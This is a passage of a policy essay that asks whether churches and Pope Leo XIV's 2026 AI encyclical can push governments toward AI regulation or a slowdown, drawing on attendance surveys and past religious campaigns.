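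The Bible Society now argues that young Christians practice their faith more than older ones. It cites a Pew survey in which 50 percent of Christians aged 18 to 34 attended church monthly, compared with 34 percent of older Christians. NatCen also found a gap, but it averaged only six points and was slightly larger before the pandemic. Young Christians seem to be a small and fairly committed group, as they were before the pandemic.

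More recently, *Nearly a third of UK evangelicals are new, survey finds*, in Evangelicals Now, reported on a September 2026 survey organized by an evangelical ministry. If nearly a third of evangelicals had started attending church in the past two years and nobody had left, their congregations would have grown by almost half. Head counts could easily confirm growth on that scale, and the claim is weak until someone publishes them.

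In the United States there is better evidence of a pause in religious decline. Cooperman (2026), in *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, found no clear sign that any age group Pew can follow over time has become more religious. Mbah reports in *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?* that monthly attendance was 33 percent in 2020 and 34 percent in 2026. The research institute PRRI surveyed about 40,000 adults and found that 26 percent attended weekly in 2025, the same as a year earlier and down from 31 percent in 2013, according to Christian Today's *New study casts doubt on talk of religious revival in US*.

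The argument that religious decline will resume rests on younger Americans being less religious than older ones. In 2025, 83 percent of the oldest Americans identified with a religion, compared with 55 percent of those born between 1995 and 2002, according to Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (2025). Even if nobody changed their beliefs, the national share would fall as older people died, unless the next generation were more religious.

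In Pew's 2026 survey, 41 percent of people aged 18 to 22 said they attended religious services at least monthly, compared with 27 percent of those aged about 23 to 26. Young men were more likely to attend than young women (47 percent compared with 35 percent), which Pew had never seen before. PRRI offers a different explanation for the changing balance between the sexes. The share of women under 30 with no religion rose from 29 percent in 2013 to 43 percent in 2025, which brought them level with young men.

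The youngest adults have looked religious before and then attended less as they got older. In 2007, 52 percent of them attended monthly, slightly more than people a few years older, but by 2014 their attendance had fallen further than that of the older group. Pew Research Center suggests that many people this age still live with their parents and follow the family's habits. The gap between the youngest adults and those slightly older is much wider in 2026 than it was in 2007, so the pattern may not repeat. However, each survey includes few people that age, and Pew's 2025 survey had only 154 respondents born in 2003 or later. A campaign planned for the next few years can reasonably assume that attendance will stay about where it is.

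### Clergy who stay off the subject

American clergy are free to preach about public issues, but many rarely do. The National Congregations Study, which the sociologist Mark Chaves directs, interviews leaders of a representative sample of American congregations. In its first wave in 1998, about a quarter of congregations had told worshippers about an opportunity for political activity in the previous year, and only about 4 percent had a group that lobbied elected officials.

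The study also found that the typical congregation has about 70 regular participants, and that roughly a tenth of congregations have about half of all churchgoers. An organizer with limited time would reach more people by persuading the pastors of a few hundred large churches than by writing to every minister in a state. But a pastor with thousands of members is also more likely to have members from both political parties.

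Whether clergy speak about an issue depends as much on the subject as on their temperament. In 2016 Pew asked Americans who had recently attended services what they had heard from their clergy. About four in ten had heard about religious liberty, and a similar share about homosexuality, but only about one in five had heard about the environment or economic inequality. Few Catholics heard about the 1983 letter from the pulpit, and most bishops later left climate change out of their columns. Surveys about clergy and artificial intelligence have mostly asked whether ministers use it to write sermons, which doesn't show how often they preach about its dangers.

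Congregations may also prefer the silence. A 2026 survey mentioned in Pew Research Center's *Religious Restrictions Around the World* found that most Americans want churches to stay out of politics. Respondents may have been thinking of candidate endorsements rather than sermons about debt or weapons, so the finding probably overstates the objection to a moral campaign.

### Members who follow their party

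Churchgoers don't always agree with their leaders, as conservative Catholics' reaction to *Laudato si'* showed. Trust in churches now also differs sharply by party. In a June 2026 Gallup poll, 57 percent of Republicans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in organized religion, compared with 29 percent of independents and 17 percent of Democrats.

The same split appears among the young people who may be returning. Among 18- to 22-year-olds, 55 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats attend monthly, though Mbah notes that these young Democrats also attend more often than several older groups in their party. Between 2001–05 and 2021–25, the share of Democrats who call religion very important fell by 23 points, to 37 percent. The share among Black adults fell by 22 points but is still 63 percent, which leaves Black churches with one of the most committed memberships in the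 country.

Political campaigning by churches may have caused some of the decline in religious affiliation. The sociologists Michael Hout and Claude Fischer argued in 2002 that many liberals and moderates had stopped claiming a religion because they associated it with the Christian right. They found that most of the newly unaffiliated still held religious beliefs, which is more consistent with objections to churches than with a loss of faith. If Hout and Fischer are right, a church that campaigns on a divisive question may lose some of the people it hoped to mobilize.

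The people who trust churches most now belong mainly to the party that is usually more skeptical of arms control and foreign aid, which is awkward for campaigners on peace or poverty. Churches could carry a message to these people that a secular peace group could not, as Spencer Bachus's constituents did on debt. But when the party has already taken a position, many churchgoers will probably follow it.

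### How many Americans would hear about a campaign in church

A rough estimate needs only a few numbers. It rests on these assumptions:

1. The United States has about 270 million adults.
2. In an ordinary week 26 percent of them attend in person, as Gallup found in 2023, which makes about 70 million people.
3. Clergy who support the campaign mention it at one week's services, and their congregations are of average size.
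4. Everyone present notices and remembers.

The share of clergy who would raise the subject is the least certain number. Three figures from Catholic surveys can stand in for it, although they measure what people recalled hearing, not what priests did. The last column halves the audience to allow for people overstating their attendance.

| Share of clergy who raise it | Where the share comes from | People who hear | If real attendance is half what people report |
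|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Parishioners in Richmond, Virginia, who learned of the 1983 letter from the pulpit | 7 million | 3.5 million |
| 28% | Catholics who had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, 1989 | 20 million | 10 million |
| 70% | Catholics who had heard their clergy speak about abortion, 1989 | 49 million | 25 million |

The middle row is the most realistic for a new cause with organized support, at 4 to 7 percent of adults. Pew finds that 34 percent of adults, about 92 million people, attend at least monthly. So if the same 28 percent of clergy spoke every week for two months, the total would rise only from 20 million to about 26 million. The main gain would be that regular attenders would hear the message eight times.

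### Where small numbers are enough

An audience of 10 or 20 million is too small to swing national opinion by itself, but it is large for a lobbying campaign, and the Quakers lobby with far fewer people. If one listener in a hundred wrote to Congress, they would send 100,000 to 200,000 letters, compared with Jubilee 2000's 250,000 over two years.

Few other organizations bring as many people together as often as religious bodies do. American unions have about 14 million members, but many never attend a meeting. The more than 350,000 US congregations are spread across nearly every congressional district, and most have a meeting place, a mailing list and a weekly gathering. Religious decline has shrunk this network much less than it has weakened its leaders' authority.

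A pope can also reach people who never go to church. Far more American Catholics came across Francis's views on global warming in the media than in church. Pope Leo XIV was popular early in his papacy. In July 2025, Gallup found that 57 percent of Americans viewed him favorably and 11 percent unfavorably, the highest net favorability of any public figure in the poll. That September, Pew found that 84 percent of American Catholics viewed him favorably.

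Both polls came before his encyclical, when he had said little that either party disliked. Francis had been popular too, but his favorable rating in Gallup's polls fell from 76 percent in early 2014 to 59 percent in July 2015, a few weeks after *Laudato si'*. Among conservatives it fell from 72 percent to 45 percent.

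## Whether these ways of working can succeed on AI

Pope Leo can speak directly to the people who build advanced AI. Executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met him at the Vatican in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?*, and a co-founder of Anthropic helped present his encyclical the following May. He has much less influence over the American government. No government appears to have adopted a law or treaty on AI risk because of a religious campaign. How likely one is to do so depends heavily on what campaigners ask for, because AI proposals differ as widely as debt relief and disarmament did in how much governments would have to give up.

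### Letters to Washington

In May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump in support of AI tools that cure diseases but against "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" (quoted in Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). The next month several committee chairmen of the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops asked Congress for a regulatory framework based on ethical principles (USCCB, *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities*, 2025).

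Religious leaders joined a larger fight that autumn, when some members of Congress wanted to use the annual defense bill to stop states from regulating AI. On 24 November more than 40 religious leaders and scholars asked the leaders of both parties not to block state laws. They included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the conservative lawyer Mat Staver, many rabbis and the directors of a Mormon women's group. They wanted to protect children, workers and people whose faces appear in fake pornography. They wrote that they were not asking Congress to halt progress, and they did not mention the risk of losing control of AI.

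Congress left the measure out of the defense bill, but the religious leaders had joined a side that was already winning. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a similar measure that summer. In a November poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank critical of the technology industry, 57 percent of voters opposed the idea. Trump still signed an executive order in December to weaken state AI laws. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) also describes Christian leaders' influence on a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican.

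The National Association of Evangelicals has since joined other religious groups in asking the House for limits on chatbots that encourage self-harm or addiction. In April 2026 another group of faith leaders wrote to the armed services committees about autonomous weapons, as Axios (2026) reported.

### The encyclical and its launch

In October 2025 Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the pope on AI, signed a public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signers wanted governments to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Other signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Meghan Markle. Benanti signed for himself, so his signature did not commit the Holy See.

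Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026 but dated it 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution. He called for robust regulation of AI and a slowdown in its development, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He also wants public oversight of data, ethical checks by companies, equal access to basic digital tools and no race to build AI weapons. But he writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) that technology is not in itself hostile to humanity.

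Pope Leo XIV attended the launch of his encyclical, which popes usually leave to cardinals. One of the speakers was Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend," as PBS News reported, and for critics who would tell the AI laboratories when they were failing. In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope accepted, in the name of the Church, Olah's invitation to "walk together."

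The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* calls Olah's part in the launch a "fundamentally hollow gesture." Anthropic had recently dropped its promise to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. Olah's remarks about his own industry carry some weight because they went against its interests, but he committed Anthropic to nothing. Deseret News (2026) reports that Anthropic has also held a series of meetings with religious leaders about how its models can draw on different wisdom traditions. Churches that rely on one company for technical advice may find it harder to criticize that company, and opponents can accuse them of lobbying for it. The American bishops of 1983 had questioned witnesses who disagreed with one another, which protected them from this charge.

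Supporters of regulation welcomed the encyclical. The New York Times' *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI* (2026) quotes one who saw Leo's Church as an institution finally powerful enough to stand up for their ideas. PauseAI's *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo* used the encyclical to support the group's campaign for a halt, though much of its argument was about jobs. America Magazine (2026) reported that Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, mocked the encyclical on television, saying he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of the pope's role.

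Some people in Silicon Valley also think the pope should stay out of debates about AI. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* answers that Leo is a mathematician and leads a network of more than 1,400 universities and 230,000 schools and other educational institutions. This overstates his expertise, since he studied mathematics as an undergraduate and most of those schools have no special expertise in AI. A better answer is that a pope can consult experts, as the bishops did on nuclear strategy, and that deciding how much danger to accept is partly a moral question.

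Before the encyclical appeared, Brookings' *Pope Leo’s moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026) suggested that Leo's views might broaden public thinking even if governments ignored them. No one seems to have tested this by surveying the same people before and after the encyclical, as several teams did for *Laudato si'*. Americans of both parties have become more worried about data centers, electricity bills and AI itself since May, so a rise in concern alone would not show how much of it was due to the pope. Judging by the surveys on Francis, a reasonable guess is a change of a few points among weekly churchgoers.

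### The Rome Declaration and the question of a pause

About 200 people met in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo from 14 to 16 July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included 30 Nobel laureates, around 20 leading AI researchers and several former heads of state (Religion Watch, *On/File*, 2026). The Domus Communis Foundation organized the meeting, and Maryann Cusimano Love, an international relations professor, helped draft a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons (The Catholic University of America, *Professor Helps Draft Global Declaration on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

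The participants adopted what they called the Rome Declaration. Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the full text, contains three demands about severe harm:

1. Governments, companies and international organizations should "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared verification and testing. "Frontier" means the most advanced systems.
2. Nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor it and stop it.
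3. A treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons.

These are the closest that any Vatican-hosted gathering has come to what campaigners on AI risk want. But the wording leaves governments plenty of room. They could "enable" a slowdown without slowing down, much as the House freeze resolution of 1983 left the American and Soviet governments to decide when to stop. A general could describe almost any use of AI in nuclear command as careful rather than reckless. The participants adopted the text as individuals, so it binds no government.

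Wysocki (2026) reports in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that Leo had discussed a pause well before the idea caused an uproar in September 2026. By then several AI companies, including Anthropic, had called for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up. On 28 September, flying home from France, Leo answered a question about what the United States and China should do to prevent a catastrophe. He said the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that political leaders, AI companies and others should sit down and talk. He added that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to make sure AI never reaches a point where it "could destroy humanity."

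The question, which mentioned both governments, was the pope's clearest opportunity until then to name one policy, but he called for dialogue. That keeps him acceptable to more people as a host, but it leaves campaigners without a papal demand as definite as the one Jubilee 2000 took from Leviticus.

### AI compared with the earlier causes

Jubilee 2000 made a single demand with a deadline, and the freeze campaign's demand was short enough to put on a ballot. Leo's encyclical is 42,300 words long, while the Rome Declaration covers jobs, education, cyberattacks and nuclear disarmament as well as a slowdown. The superintelligence statement that Benanti signed is much simpler. A demand for a pause could be equally simple, but campaigners would soon have to explain which systems it covers, how long it lasts and who decides when work may resume.

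People could easily picture the harms that the earlier campaigns opposed. Cambodian amputees told diplomats what mines had done to them, and doctors explained what a nuclear explosion does to a city. Some harms from AI also have witnesses. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, attended the November 2025 conference at the Vatican. But nobody can testify about losing control of AI, because that has not happened. Campaigners against nuclear war also warned of a war on a scale that had never happened, but they had photographs of Hiroshima.

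Verification worked on missiles because inspectors could watch a crew destroy one and subtract it from the total, but an AI model is a file that its owner can copy and hide. The equipment is easier to find, since training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialized chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, and few companies can make the chips. An agreement could limit the chips and let inspectors count them. But the same chips run ordinary services, and negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly as researchers learn to do more with fewer chips. The day before the laureates met, 20 specialists at a workshop in Rome discussed what governments can learn about AI from nuclear and other weapons treaties, according to Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

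The Rome signers complained that a few countries and companies control the most advanced AI. This concentration partly helps a campaign, because an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. Popes have had their clearest successes when only a few people had to agree. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because governments built the nuclear arsenals and could order their own laboratories to stop, whereas they need a law or an emergency power to stop an AI company. Religious investors cannot force the companies to stop either, since founders control the votes at several of them.

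Restricting AI differs from debt relief most in its cost. Debt relief was cheap and threatened no lobby, but a strict AI law could take away companies' most valuable products, and officials would fear falling behind China. Hundreds of millions of people also use AI for work, study or medical questions, while civilians had no use for landmines. Patients who hoped for cures were the hardest opponents religious groups faced in the stem cell debate, and AI users are far more numerous.

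The two evangelical ministers tried to avoid this problem by accepting useful tools and opposing only machines that nobody can control. *Splicing Life* had similarly distinguished treating a patient's cells from changing inherited genes. Such distinctions are harder to maintain in AI because the same general system may help a chemist find a drug and someone else find a poison.

Earlier campaigners also had more time. The Catholic bishops took two and a half years over their letter on nuclear war, and Jubilee 2000 had four years before its deadline. Leo identified AI as a major challenge within days of his election in May 2025 and still needed a year to publish an encyclical. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months AI could direct a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet. If he is roughly right, a pastoral letter begun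 now would come too late. Churches can issue joint statements quickly, but the clergy who signed Jeremy Rifkin's text in 1983 turned out to disagree about what it meant. Churches could save time by agreeing on a position before an accident makes legislators want one.

These conditions vary with the demand, as three examples show.

| Condition | A treaty keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | An American law licensing the most powerful systems | A slowdown agreed by the United States and China |
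|---|---|---|---|
| Simple demand | Yes | No; legislators must define which systems need a license | Yes at first, though the terms are complicated |
| Harm people can picture | An accidental nuclear war | Depends on the danger the law is meant to prevent | Loss of control, which has no past example |
| Something to inspect | Very little, since command systems are secret | Chips, data centers and company records | Chips and data centers in both countries |
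| Who can block it | Each nuclear-armed state, for its own forces | 41 senators or the president | Either leader |
| Cost to them | Low | High for a few companies | High, but lower if both sides comply |

The nuclear treaty comes closest to debt relief. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so two of the governments that would have to sign have already accepted the principle. The Holy See could also negotiate as a state. The treaty's main weaknesses are that compliance would be hard to check and that it would address only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

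### Busby's conditions applied to an agreed slowdown

The coordinated slowdown in the Rome Declaration is a harder test and closer to what campaigners on AI risk most want. Joshua Busby's six conditions for a successful moral campaign can be applied to it one at a time.

The first of these, the international setting, is far from calm, since the United States has been at war with Iran and treats AI as a contest with China. Campaigners also have no date like the millennium to focus attention. Only a serious accident could have the same effect, and they can neither plan nor wish for one. They do have better information than usual, since Hinton, Bengio and the heads of some AI companies have all warned of extreme danger, though Trump calls efforts to limit AI a political conspiracy.

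The appeal to human control fits well in both countries. When Xi met Trump in Washington in September 2026, he said that AI must remain "always under human control," and Pope Leo has said much the same in religious terms. Because this appeal does not rely on scripture, it could work in Beijing the way an appeal to responsible membership of the international community worked in Tokyo.

Stopping is hard mainly because each side fears that its rival will continue. An agreement would make stopping much easier than doing so alone, but only if both sides could verify it. Technical work on inspecting chips and data centers is therefore more useful to a religious campaign than another statement of principle.

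The slowdown is therefore a case of what Busby calls costly moral action, and the gatekeepers will decide the outcome. Xi gave up nothing by saying what he did, and nobody knows what he would accept. Trump has called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax" and dismissed calls for regulation. At their September meeting, the two leaders agreed only to explore a way to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On Busby's account, the slowdown fails for now, though he would expect a different president, a change of mind or a frightening incident to alter that. Ronald Reagan also opposed the freeze campaigners' demands at first, but he personally disliked nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that Trump feels the same way about AI.

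Leo is also badly placed to mediate between them. He and Trump argued in public in April over the war in Iran, and Leo has criticized the administration's treatment of migrants. The Holy See has no diplomatic relations with Beijing. By contrast, in 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev were both willing to hear from John XXIII, and both wanted a way out of the missile crisis.

### The case for expecting influence

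Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics who attended the July assembly, thinks that hardly anyone but the Vatican could have brought such a varied group together. He is right, because companies that compete with each other and governments that distrust each other can attend a meeting at the Vatican without appearing to give way to a rival. He is too generous about the pope's reach when he estimates that he himself might reach a million people and the pope two billion. There are about 1.4 billion Catholics, and few of those in the United States heard about earlier papal teaching in church.

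Olah wants independent outsiders to push the companies because people inside them face pressure to release products. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, saw an unusual openness to such voices in Silicon Valley in late 2025. His evidence was the strong backlash when the investor Marc Andreessen posted a meme mocking the pope's call for moral discernment. An online backlash is weak evidence of what companies will do, and Green expected some of them to go on the attack.

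Religious conservatives inside the Republican Party offer a more promising route. Michael Toscano, who works on technology at the Institute for Family Studies, says that many executive branch staff, especially religious ones, are disappointed with the administration's approach to AI. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, said in May 2025 that the American government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI but that he thought the Church was. Vance has repeatedly warned against too much regulation, so he may want the Church to advise people while the government leaves the companies alone.

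The debt campaign supports Toscano's argument, since churchgoers from Spencer Bachus's own district helped win him over. Most Americans who trust churches are now Republicans. Unlike climate change in 2015, AI does not yet divide the parties cleanly. The president's attacks on the idea that AI is dangerous may soon change that, because many churchgoers follow their party once it takes a clear position. Campaigners who want to use this route probably have less time than those who want to change the law.

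Hopes for the encyclical often rest on *Rerum Novarum*, which *Transformer* credits with helping to inspire child labor laws, shorter working hours and Europe's Christian Democratic parties. Those changes took decades, and unions, socialists and employers' own interests also contributed to them.

### The case against

Matthew Sanders, who runs Longbeard, a company that makes AI products for the Catholic Church, told Religion News Service before the encyclical that the pope would "basically just be wasting his time" if he asked for a halt. Sanders argued that AI would not pause because the United States and China were competing over it. He sells AI, so a pause could hurt his business, but his argument does not depend on his interests. The competition explains why Trump rejects limits and why companies that favor a slowdown have not stopped on their own. It does not make an agreement impossible,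 since Washington and Moscow limited their weapons while they were enemies, but they did so after years of talks and could count the weapons they were limiting.

Another objection is that religious leaders care mainly about work, children and human dignity, so even a successful campaign would leave the risk of catastrophe untouched. There is plenty of evidence that these are their main concerns. When leaders of 11 religious traditions met in Hiroshima in July 2024 to sign the Rome Call, a Vatican-backed statement of AI ethics, they did not dwell on an apocalyptic threat, according to Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*. *Transformer* expected the encyclical to concentrate on children, jobs and relationships, and reported that activists were petitioning the pope to take the end of civilization more seriously. Three days before his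 remarks on the plane, Leo warned delegates at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, that people were discarding human dignity for efficiency and productivity (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*).

The objection is out of date as a description of religious leaders, but it is still mostly right about what religious groups lobby for. The evangelical ministers' letter, the text Benanti signed, the Rome Declaration and Leo's words in September all deal with loss of control. The National Association of Evangelicals has also recorded a podcast with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. But religious groups asked Congress to protect state laws, children and workers, and the closest they came to lobbying against a catastrophe was the letter on autonomous weapons.

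That difference matters because legislators can easily satisfy the first set of concerns. A law on chatbots for children would be popular and would hardly slow the development of more powerful systems, and Congress could pass it and consider the matter closed. But an agency with the power to test chatbots for one kind of harm could later test systems for others, and a congressional staff member who has met a pastor about children's safety is more likely to take the pastor's next call. The outcome depends partly on whether religious lobbyists specifically ask for testing or licensing. Catholic politicians in several countries have at least heard from Leo directly. In August 2026 he spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network about AI, which his *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026) calls "one of the defining questions of our age."

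Other skeptics expect *Magnifica Humanitas* to have as little effect as *Laudato si'*, which moved polls slightly and did not change what governments had already planned to do. The comparison is reasonable, though Leo is in a weaker position in one respect, because Francis could support a negotiation that was nearly finished and Leo has none. But some AI companies say they want to slow down if others do, and Francis had no similar statements from the oil industry.

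Technical specialists may also take over the debate, as bioethicists did with genetic engineering. Governments will probably ask whether a system passes a test for dangerous abilities, and churches have little to contribute to designing that test. Churches can still press governments on what should happen if a system fails, and on whether anyone should build a machine that people cannot stop, however useful it would be.
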